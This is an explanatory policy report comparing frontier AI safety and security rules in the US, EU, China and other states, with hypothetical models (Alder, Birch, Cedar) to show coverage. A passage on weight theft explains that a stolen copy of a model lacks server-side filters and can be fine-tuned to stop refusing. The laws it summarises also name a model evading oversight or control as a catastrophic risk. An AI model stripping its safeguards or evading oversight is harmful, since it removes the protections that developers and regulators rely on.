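# How national AI safety rules differ, and whether governments protect AI systems from foreign adversaries

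## What do AI safety rules and AI security rules protect, and from whom?

Governments write two kinds of rules about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Safety rules are meant to stop an AI system from harming people, whether through misuse, through malfunction or because its operators lose control of it. Security rules are meant to protect the system and the know-how behind it from theft, copying and sabotage, including by people working for foreign governments. Several states also have rules on what a system may say about politics, or on which foreigners may use it.

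Governments worry most about frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. A general-purpose model can do different jobs, such as drafting a contract and debugging a program, whereas older systems did one. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are frontier models.

### Why a copy is enough

A model of this kind is a neural network, a program whose many small processing units pass numbers to one another through connections of varying strength. During training, the network processes enormous quantities of text, images or audio, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections whenever the network makes a mistake. The final strengths are the model's weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds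 of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

All of that spending produces a file containing the model's weights. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, estimated that the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, which a handful of hard drives can hold. Whoever copies the file skips the training and, by RAND's account, then needs only computing power and the model's architecture, which is the layout of the network before training. RAND estimated that running the model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might work it out from the weights anyway.

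Someone who holds a copy of a model's weights can avoid the developer's safeguards. Some safeguards, such as filters that catch dangerous requests and monitoring of accounts, are not in the copy because they run as separate software on the developer's own servers. The developer also trains the model itself to refuse certain requests, but anyone with the weights can train it further until it stops refusing. Bengio and colleagues describe a sturdier defence, which is to remove harmful material from the training data before training starts. This can resist such retraining about ten times as effectively as defences that developers add afterwards, though the model may also lose some useful abilities.

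Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. People can use a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a partner. (Open-weight is a looser term than open source, which normally implies that the developer also publishes the training code and data.) Publishing weights lets researchers with little money study and adapt the model, and lets a hospital run it on its own machines without sending patients' records to anyone. But nobody can undo the release, because other copies remain after a website deletes its own. If the developer finds a flaw, it cannot make every user install the fix.

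RAND points out that guarding any particular copy of a model's weights is pointless once the weights are public. Security rules therefore matter for closed and unreleased models. The value of stealing one depends partly on how far it is ahead of the models anyone can download for free. That lead has shrunk, and at the start of 2026 Bengio and colleagues put it at less than a year on prominent benchmarks. Models that the leading companies have not released would be more valuable to steal.

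A developer can also copy part of a model without access to its file. In distillation, the developer trains another model on the original's outputs so that it learns to imitate the original. Companies routinely do this with their own models because it is cheap. The Chinese company DeepSeek used reasoning outputs from its R1 model to refine another of its models, V3, for a reported $10,000, not counting V3's original training. A rival can try the same thing on a closed model by sending it a large number of questions through the ordinary service. Because this doesn't require a break-in, locking the server room doesn't prevent it.

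Lawmakers need a way to define frontier models, preferably one that a company can apply before it starts training. Several use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations per second would take more than three thousand years to reach that total, which is why developers use so many chips at once. South Korea and China have reference points near the same figure, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary on the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's website.

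Measuring models by compute is convenient, but a fixed threshold becomes outdated as methods improve. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the compute language models needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take an eighth as many in two years, and a new model with that ability would fall below the threshold. The California law requires a state agency to reconsider the law's definitions every year.

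### Four aims that one government may hold at once

The most familiar aim is to protect people from an AI system. The California law, for example, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon.

A government may also want to protect its political order from AI outputs. It does this through content control, which requires outputs to stay within limits the state sets. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since 2023, require providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and forbid content that incites people to overturn the socialist system.

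Security rules protect AI systems from foreign states. Chinese authorities have directed the country's leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States so that they do not accidentally reveal sensitive information there, according to a history of Chinese AI policy by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025), an American think tank. This direction is meant to protect what researchers know, which a firewall cannot do.

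Finally, a government may try to deny foreign states the use of advanced AI. It can impose export controls, which are legal limits on passing goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons. Governments usually enforce these through licences. In October 2022 the United States restricted China's access to the advanced chips needed to train large models. A government can also set access rules, which determine who may use a model based on nationality, location, ownership or purpose. These rules can block even people who only log in from abroad.

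The chip controls restrict hardware, but governments can also restrict the models themselves. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a set of policy options from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, included bans on the wide distribution of weights, export controls on them, and limits on who may query a model online. The agency thought such measures might keep "countries of concern" from building on American models. It also warned that they would hinder researchers who examine models for safety faults, and that they would achieve little if other countries kept publishing their own weights.

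That warning is one case where the two aims conflict, and the California law contains another. The law is meant to make developers open with the public about risk, but it lets them redact whatever would endanger their cybersecurity or the national security of the United States. It also serves security directly, since the published plan must cover how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer. It is therefore more useful to classify individual clauses as "safety" or "security" than to classify whole laws.

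Rival states can share safety aims but not security aims. The US and Chinese governments both have reason to fear a terrorist with an AI-designed pathogen, and according to GCSP's commentary, they are concerned with the same few catastrophic risks even as they fight over chips. But China has nothing to agree to in a rule that keeps American model weights from Chinese intelligence. The term "AI safety" can obscure which aims the two countries share. Until late 2022, it largely meant content control in China, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, so a Chinese and an American official could both have endorsed the phrase while meaning quite different things.

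A hypothetical example shows how much the aims of safety and security rules can differ. Suppose a company in California trains a closed model named Alder. Outside testers spend a month trying to get it to help with a nerve agent, without success. Either Alder refuses or, when they trick it into answering, a filter blocks the answer. The company publishes its risk plan and releases the model. The next night, an engineer paid by a foreign intelligence service copies the weights. Within a week, the service is running Alder on its own chips without the filter and training it to stop refusing.

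The tests were sound, but they measured Alder with its safeguards in place and under its developer's control, so they could not show how the weights would behave if someone else had them. Under the California law, the theft alone would not be a reportable incident, because unauthorised copying of weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury.

Now suppose the reverse, that Alder is secure but unsafe. The company keeps it in a guarded building, vets every employee, and never loses any data. But Alder confidently gives wrong advice about drug doses, and some of the people who follow it end up in hospital. Content control would not help these patients either, because Alder could decline every question about a forbidden political subject and still get the dose wrong.

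### Two disputed questions

One claim is that authoritarian governments constrain AI mainly for domestic economic reasons. Much of the evidence comes from China, and some of it supports the claim. Fear that AI will put people out of work has risen steeply there over two years, among ordinary people and, as far as outsiders can tell, among senior officials. Matt Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* traces this rise through policy documents and state media. Semafor reported in 2026 that Beijing had warned companies not to cut jobs because of AI. A Chinese court held in 2025 that replacing a worker with AI is not a valid ground for dismissal. However, the government also wants 70 percent adoption of AI in key sectors by 2027.

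Other evidence fits poorly with an economic purpose. The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026) reports that the developer Zhipu AI, when it filed to sell shares in Hong Kong, warned investors that Chinese rules made it a gatekeeper against information the government deems illegal, and that it could face serious consequences for failing to comply. According to the Carnegie history, economic concerns have even worked against regulation, since China's leaders have tended to loosen control over AI companies when growth was weak and tighten it when they felt strong.

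The plausibility of the claim about motive depends largely on what counts as an economic reason. Lawfare's *The Political Limits of China’s AI Diffusion Ambitions* (2026) discusses Beijing's commitment to stable employment alongside its fear of collective action, and a rule against AI layoffs addresses both. The claim is fairly plausible if that rule counts as economic, but not if the government mostly fears crowds of unemployed people. China is also only one of several authoritarian states.

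The other dispute is whether any government protects AI systems well enough against hostile states. Private companies own most frontier models and provide most of their security. How much protection is enough depends on the attacker. RAND's scale of security levels runs from SL1 to SL5, which is meant to resist the best-resourced state operations. Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand such attackers. They add that companies lack the classified intelligence about threats that governments hold.

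As of December 2025, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. This is only weak evidence that none had occurred, because a spy service that had copied a model would have every reason to keep quiet, and the victim might not know. Leaks have happened. By 2024, RAND knew of one irreversible leak of a model that was then among the strongest in the world, and possibly a second. It cited press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

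Weights may be easier to protect than what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make models better or cheaper to train. A company can lock weights in one place, but insights are spread across code, chat messages and the memories of employees, who can reveal them in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most developers could put basic protections in place quickly. The strongest protections, which include shielded facilities and limits on researchers' travel, would in their view change how a company works and might be out of reach without a government's help.

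## How do the rules of the United States, the European Union, China and other states differ?

AI safety rules differ more in which models they cover than in what they require of developers. A company that trains a general-purpose model with 5 × 10^25 operations must meet the European Union's strictest duties for such models, but none of the duties in the American state laws on frontier models. China's rules would apply to the same model once the Chinese public could use it, and would apply equally to a far smaller chatbot. European and American laws mostly require developers to write a plan for severe risks, run tests, publish an account of both, and report promptly when something goes wrong.

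### Washington's voluntary review

Congress has passed no law on frontier models, so federal policy rests largely on Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order instructs federal agencies, places no duty on developers and sets no compute threshold. Agencies must build a classified test of models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model".

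A participating developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and it can help officials choose those partners. Because that release is limited, the public may wait longer than 30 days. The order states that it does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

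The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, says this could leave gaps because a major developer might decline to take part, officials might define covered models narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the danger. It also warns that gathering sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems would create a new target for attackers.

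The agencies had 60 days to turn the order into a working framework. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House had still not released it on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October outsiders still did not know, among other things, which models the framework covers, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

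Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people briefed on White House meetings with industry on 4 August. According to their account in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used them. Officials encouraged companies to submit nearly finished models.

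The framework leaves out open-weight models. This is odd, because a review before release is most useful when the developer cannot withdraw the model afterwards. The omission does little harm while the best open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones, but the harm grows as they catch up.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by the same Adam Conner for the Center for American Progress, a progressive advocacy organisation, argues that the scheme is not really voluntary because companies cannot safely refuse. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it launched the model broadly only after the administration agreed in July. One company's compliance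 is weak evidence of a licensing system, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to cooperate. Still, the controls on Anthropic's models may make other developers reluctant to refuse, despite the order's no-licensing clause.

### Three state laws with shared definitions

State legislatures have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's new law takes effect in stages from the same day. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) says the three laws appear to be deliberately coordinated. All three use California's threshold of 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer.

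Every developer above that threshold must publish a report at or before a model's release. A small company's report can be little more than a product page with the release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions and contact details. Companies with more than $500 million in revenue, the threshold in California and the other two states, must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. These companies also publish a risk plan, which the laws call a frontier AI framework.

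A single incident counts as "catastrophic" here only if it contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

The California and Illinois laws set no level of risk at which a company must hold a model back. Under the California law, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI rules as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer chooses its own risk thresholds, describes its safeguards, and is liable if it does not follow its own plan. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company classed as large. Smaller frontier developers also have duties, but the penalty clause names only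 the large ones, and Illinois copied that clause almost unchanged.

New York's bill was tougher at first. Early versions required outside audits, protected whistleblowers and covered cheap models distilled from larger ones, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The coverage of distilled models was probably a reaction to DeepSeek. The final text contained none of these provisions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but complained that it lacked "adequate specificity", and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

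The amendments in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeal and replace the earlier article. They give the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write further rules, so the department may be able to tighten the requirements without another vote. New York also kept a shorter deadline for reporting critical safety incidents, 72 hours compared with 15 days in California. Both states require a report within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

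From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year, which neither of the other states requires. Neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the company may forbid note-taking or insist that the auditor read them on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

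This auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and its own plan, not whether the model is safe, so a company with a weak plan could pass by following it. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) also predicts a shortage of auditors, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers may never have run a formal audit.

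It is too early to tell how well any of these rules work. California's emergency services office does not have to start publishing annual summaries of incident reports until 2027, and Illinois's first summary is due in 2029.

Congress could also override the states before the evidence comes in. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill, and in December Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Lawmakers have since tried offering federal rules in exchange for overriding the states. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, which one safety group said does too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Under the draft, a federal body would license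 independent organisations to audit the developers of large models, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September Senate negotiators wanted to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The power to block models would go beyond anything in the three state laws, but the proposal was still a draft. California and Illinois have prepared for a federal law by letting developers comply with an equivalent federal standard instead of the state's rules. Illinois will accept a federal standard only if it includes independent audits.

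### Europe's lower line and larger fines

The European Union's AI Act covers more models than the state laws do. According to CSIS, its basic duties, technical documentation and a copyright policy, begin at about 10^23 operations. At 10^25, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning that its failures could cause large-scale harm across the Union. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

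The threshold creates a presumption that a developer may contest under Article 52 of the Act by arguing that its model exceptionally poses no such risk. The European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, can also designate models below the threshold, which lets it address small models that become dangerous through better methods. California's legislature considered but dropped a weaker version of this power, under which the attorney general would have had to ask lawmakers for permission.

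The Act states these duties in broad terms, and a Code of Practice gives the detail. The EU published the code on 10 July 2025 after consulting nearly 1,000 participants, according to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must let outsiders evaluate their models, whereas the Illinois auditor inspects the company. Signatories are exempt from this requirement if a model is similar to one already considered safe or if they cannot find suitable experts.

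Companies objected that the outside evaluations went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the code's working groups, replied that developers should not "grade their own homework".

The code also covers harms that American legislators left out, including large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. Its reporting deadlines depend on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for damage to health, rights, property or the environment. New York and Illinois require some reports sooner, but about far fewer events. If the hypothetical model Alder caused one patient's death by giving bad advice about drug doses, its developer would probably have to report the death in Europe but probably not in California, where the law's list of critical safety incidents covers deaths only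 from stolen weights, loss of control or a catastrophe.

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Article 101 of the Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million, compared with up to $1 million for a single violation in California. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

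Europe has been loosening another part of the Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. It would postpone the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, and the rules for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. One reason was that the technical standards were late. In March 2026 the Council and the Parliament each adopted a position that restored some obligations the Commission had wanted to remove, and opened negotiations. The postponement would not change the duties of frontier model developers under the general-purpose rules.

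### China's filing system

China regulates AI services that the public can use, regardless of how much compute was used to train their models. Article 17 of the 2023 *Interim Measures* requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from any provider whose generative service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which includes ordinary public chatbots. The measures do not apply to models that a company uses only internally. By contrast, California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their own models, including the risk that a model evades oversight.

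Chinese regulators have added to these measures by addressing one problem at a time. Labelling rules in force since September 2025 require AI-generated content to carry visible or audible marks, as well as hidden marks that software can trace. In December 2025 regulators published draft rules for human-like chatbots, such as AI companions. According to the University of Turku, the draft sets strict requirements on emotional manipulation and the protection of minors, and would require providers to get separate consent before using data from people's conversations. No American frontier AI law covers these issues, although lonely teenagers may be more likely to encounter a companion chatbot than a model that helps build a weapon.

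An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, brought AI into a national statute for the first time. It commits the state to supporting AI research and calls for ethical guidelines and stronger risk assessment. In April 2026 ten government departments issued a trial guideline that tells organisations working on AI to set up ethics committees. Systems that can influence public opinion, affect people's emotions or make autonomous decisions where safety is at stake need a further review by government-organised experts. This review is closer to official approval than anything in the American state laws or the European code.

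If a provider breaks the rules, authorities can order corrections, suspend the service or apply the penalties in other laws under Article 21 of the *Interim Measures*. Local regulators have acted against AI services that had not filed. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, also runs enforcement campaigns, which have expanded from algorithms to the misuse of AI.

China's reference point of about 10^26 operations comes from a separate framework on frontier risks. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published the framework, which has its own tier for advanced systems, according to GCSP. The framework is guidance and does not have the force of the filing rules.

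### South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Framework Act took effect in January 2026. According to GCSP, its implementing decree classifies systems as high-performance based on their capability and effect on society as well as the 10^26 reference point. Developers of these systems must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and send the results to the science ministry. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

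Japan passed an AI Promotion Act in 2025 that has no compute threshold and no fines. Companies are to cooperate with government policy. Officials can investigate harmful cases and advise the companies involved, so a company that ignores the advice mainly risks damage to its reputation.

The United Kingdom had no statute on frontier models at the end of 2025. It relies on existing regulators and on its AI Security Institute, which tests leading models when developers agree to give it access. The government originally called it the AI Safety Institute, and CSIS sees the name change as part of a wider retreat from the language of safety.

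| Rules | Models covered | Main duties | Who checks | On a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal order | NSA decides, using a classified cyber test; reportedly closed models only | None; developers may give access for up to 30 days | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | No penalty in the order |
| California, in force | Above 10^26 FLOP; most duties only above $500m revenue | Risk plan, release report, incident reports in 15 days | The developer; the attorney general enforces | Up to $1m per violation |
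| New York, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California, with incident reports in 72 hours and registration | Department of Financial Services | Up to $1m, then $3m |
| Illinois, from January 2027 and 2028 | As in California | As in New York, with a yearly audit | Outside auditor from 2028; the attorney general enforces | Up to $1m, then $3m |
| European Union, enforceable since August 2026 | Presumed from 10^25 FLOP; AI Office can add others | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | AI Office; outside evaluators under the code | Up to 3% of turnover or €15m; withdrawal |
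| China | Public generative services of any size | Security assessment, filing, labels, content control | Cyberspace Administration and local regulators | Correction, suspension, penalties in other laws |
| South Korea | Around 10^26 FLOP, with capability and impact | Risk assessment and reduction | Science ministry | Up to 30m won |
| Japan | No threshold | Cooperation with policy | Government may investigate | Official advice |
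| United Kingdom | No statutory definition | None specific to frontier models | AI Security Institute, by agreement | No specific penalty |

### Two models on their way to release

Suppose an American company with $2 billion in annual revenue plans to release two closed chatbots, Birch and Cedar, in February 2027. Birch took 5 × 10^25 operations to train, which is five times the European threshold but half the American states' threshold. Cedar took 2 × 10^26, which is above both.

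Birch's developer has no obligations under the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, but it has several under European Union law. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that Birch's training compute has crossed or will cross 10^25 floating-point operations. It does not need a licence to release Birch, but it must first evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, secure it, and prepare the technical documents and copyright policy. If the company has signed the code, it may also have to bring in outside evaluators.

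To offer Birch to the public in China, the company would need to complete the security assessment and the filing, label Birch's outputs and keep them within the state's political limits. Birch falls below South Korea's reference point, so the duties for high-performance systems would probably not apply, but the company would still have to tell users they were dealing with AI. Neither Japan nor the United Kingdom has a frontier law that would delay the release.

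In the United States, the NSA may count Birch as a covered model if it is unusually good at breaking into computers, regardless of its size. Officials may then ask for 30 days of access to it, but the company can legally refuse.

The legal requirements for Cedar differ from those for Birch mainly in the American states. In California and New York, the company must publish a risk plan on its website and, at or before release, a report summarising its risk assessments. Illinois also requires a release report, and the company must file a statement naming its owners and contacts before it can operate Cedar there. Illinois will not require the risk plan or the audit until 2028, and because the audit is annual, Cedar could be on sale for months before an auditor arrived. South Korea's duties would probably apply as well. The requirements in Europe and China are the same for both models.

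If the company later used another 6 × 10^25 operations to improve Birch, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^26, Birch would become a frontier model in all three states. If Cedar came from a start-up with $80 million in revenue, the start-up could skip the risk plan and publish only the short report.

If the company published Cedar's weights, the state laws would still apply, because they count making a model available for copying and modification as deployment. The European duties on systemic risk would also apply, but the federal framework, as Axios describes it, would not.

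### How far the rules converge

CSIS reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It compared six state bills (including one that California's governor vetoed in 2024), the safety chapter of the European code, voluntary commitments that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal by Anthropic. Four measures recur across them: writing a safety framework, publishing it, assessing risks and mitigating them. The example of Cedar supports this, since a company that has written a risk plan and tested its model to comply with the EU's rules has done most of the work needed to comply with California's.

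Birch shows the limits of the finding. CSIS concludes that governments agree on how to govern a model but disagree on which models to govern. That disagreement affects most of the models. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above 10^26 operations and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26, so Europe's presumption covered about six times as many models as the state laws did. These counts are estimates, since companies rarely publish their training compute, and newer models have probably crossed the higher threshold since. As developers use more compute, the American laws will cover more models even if no legislature changes them.

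The nine frameworks are also weaker evidence of agreement than nine independent ones would be, because the same people and companies helped shape many of them. Bengio supported the vetoed California bill before he worked on the European code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, worked on both the code and the expert report that preceded California's law. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic lobbied on all sides.

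The measures that survived are largely ones that leading companies had already adopted. Stricter proposals mostly failed, including the vetoed bill's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS calls the result a minimum common denominator. It cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, a safety advocacy group, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. Companies that already had frameworks were not always doing the tests. The index predates the start of California's law, so it cannot be used to judge whether legal penalties have improved testing.

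The GW Regulatory Studies Center goes further than CSIS, arguing that the three state laws are moving the United States towards a system comparable to the EU's. Its comparison is based mostly on the European rules for high-risk systems, which require manufacturers to check their own products against safety requirements before selling them. The Center acknowledges that frontier models come under separate rules, and the difference in thresholds remains for those models.

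CSIS's sample leaves out China, but GCSP includes it and finds it moving in the same direction as the others on testing before release and rapid incident reporting. Much of GCSP's evidence on China comes from the TC260 framework and from a testing policy that the Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute, wrote with the consultancy Concordia. A Chinese company would risk far less by ignoring these documents than by launching a chatbot without the required filing.

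## Why does China constrain its own AI systems?

China enforces its rules on what chatbots tell the public, while most of its guidance on frontier risks remains voluntary. This pattern suggests that domestic economic concerns are not the government's main reason for constraining AI. Those concerns shape Chinese AI policy, but since 2017 they have led officials to relax rules more often than to write them. The main exception is the fear of job losses, which has so far produced few binding limits.

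### Four possible reasons

The Chinese government might restrain AI to manage the economy, by protecting jobs, steering investment or keeping growth steady. If so, we would expect rules to tighten where AI threatens employment or wastes capital, and economic ministries to write them.

If the Communist Party mainly wants political control, officials would probably apply the strictest rules to services with large audiences, even those built on weak models, and keep those rules even when they cost companies money.

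A government that mainly wanted to protect the public would respond to accidents and dangerous abilities. It would test a model's knowledge of pathogens at least as carefully as its answers about Taiwan, and it would be wary of open-weight releases. A government that mainly feared foreign states would focus on guarding the code and staff of a few leading laboratories, and would care much less about ordinary chatbots.

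Suppose a Chinese company wants to release a chatbot that could do the work of half a call centre. An economic planner would ask how many people will lose their jobs, a censor how the chatbot answers political questions, a safety inspector whether it helps people make poisons, and a counter-intelligence officer who has access to its code. Chinese officials may well ask all four questions, so asking any one of them reveals little about their motives. We can learn more from which answers can stop the release and which questions officials drop when the company complains.

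### How strictness has followed confidence

*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment history, divides the years since 2017 into four periods. Singer and Sheehan argue that China's leaders tighten control when they feel strong and loosen it when they feel vulnerable. They feel stronger when the economy is growing and when Chinese technology compares well with American technology.

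| Period | Economy | Leaders' view of Chinese AI | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Growth of about 6.5 percent a year | Behind, catching up | Very few |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Growth of 2.3 percent in 2020, then 8.4 percent in 2021 | Level with the United States, perhaps ahead in places | Strict, aimed at information |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Growth of 3.1 percent in 2022; youth unemployment of 21.3 percent in June 2023 | Behind again after ChatGPT | Softened |
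| Since early 2025 | Weak | Confident again after DeepSeek | Tighter in several areas |

In 2017 the government published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. The science ministry ran it, and the Cyberspace Administration played only a marginal part. Provinces and cities used subsidies and research parks to compete for companies. China's share of global equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017. Leaders believed that the country had to develop quickly to stay competitive and that regulation could come later.

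By 2020 Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and many in the party thought the country had caught up. Regulators blocked the payments company Ant Group's share sale at the last minute, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices, and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi straight after it listed in the United States. The Cyberspace Administration became the dominant technology regulator. Its March 2022 rule on recommendation algorithms required platforms to promote "positive energy", and its January 2023 rule on deepfakes required labels and real-name registration. By then hundreds of millions of people were getting their news from personalised feeds, which could displace the official top stories.

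ChatGPT's release in November 2022 ended that confidence. The economy was already slumping, the United States had just restricted chip exports, and people in several cities were protesting the government's Covid lockdowns. The Cyberspace Administration first responded in its usual way, publishing a draft rule in April 2023 that would have required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all their training data and outputs, which is effectively impossible. Scholars published suggestions for softening the draft, while Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly.

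The final version in July, the *Interim Measures*, adopted many of the suggestions. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, was the second of seven bodies to sign it, after the Cyberspace Administration. Signing order indicates influence in the Chinese bureaucracy. The government also postponed a general AI law. An analysis by Zhang Linghan, a leading Chinese scholar of AI law, reflected the prevailing view in its title, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

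DeepSeek's R1 model restored the leaders' confidence in Chinese technology in early 2025, but the economy stayed weak. Venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter compared with a year earlier. Singer and Sheehan thought these two influences, confidence in the technology and the state of the economy, were pulling in opposite directions for the first time since 2017, and did not predict which would be stronger.

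China has leaned towards control since the paper came out in July 2025. The labelling rules took effect, regulators drafted rules for companion chatbots, and ten departments issued the ethics guideline, even though growth was slowing. Confidence in technology may therefore influence China's AI regulation more than growth does.

Technological confidence also fits the first two periods better than economic growth does. Growth was healthy in 2017, yet there were hardly any rules. The crackdown began in 2020, when growth was at its lowest in years. But four periods are a small sample, and the choice of start and end dates can make a pattern look neater than it was. Another explanation for the lack of rules before 2020 is that the technology was new and regulators had not yet decided how to regulate it.

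### What officials gave up in 2023

When Chinese officials relaxed their draft AI rules in 2023, they had to choose between their aims. They dropped the requirement that would have slowed development most and kept the one that mattered most for public opinion. The draft would have required all training data to comply with the state's information controls. The Star reports that early Chinese models drew on data from sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia, which contain material that China censors. The requirement would have set companies back by months. The final version applied the controls only to the outputs of models that the general public could use.

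The December 2025 draft on companion chatbots would again require companies to train them only on government-approved information. This requirement disappeared when leaders felt behind and returned when they felt strong, which is probably the clearest evidence for Singer and Sheehan's cycle. But it is still only a draft, and the last draft with this requirement was not adopted as written.

So economic concerns largely explain when the rules tighten, but they explain little of what the rules contain. Worries about growth and technology affect how much control the government thinks it can impose, and it has directed most of that control at politics. According to Singer and Sheehan, teams from the Cyberspace Administration audit companies with a strong focus on how their models answer politically sensitive questions. The number of generative services filed with the regulator rose from 64 in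 2023 to 238 in 2024, which Singer and Sheehan take as a sign that officials trust their own ability to control the answers.

Singer and Sheehan also suggest that chatbots may worry the party less than social media does. If a chatbot says something forbidden about Taiwan, one person reads it, whereas a post can reach millions. This difference, which matters to a censor but hardly at all to an economic planner, would help explain why regulators could relax.

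Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar who studies how China regulates technology companies, puts more weight on growth. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), she argues that the rules are strategically lenient. In her view, they give the Chinese public little protection and mostly signal to industry that the state wants it to grow. This leniency may help Chinese companies in the short run, but it lets dangers build up until there is an accident.

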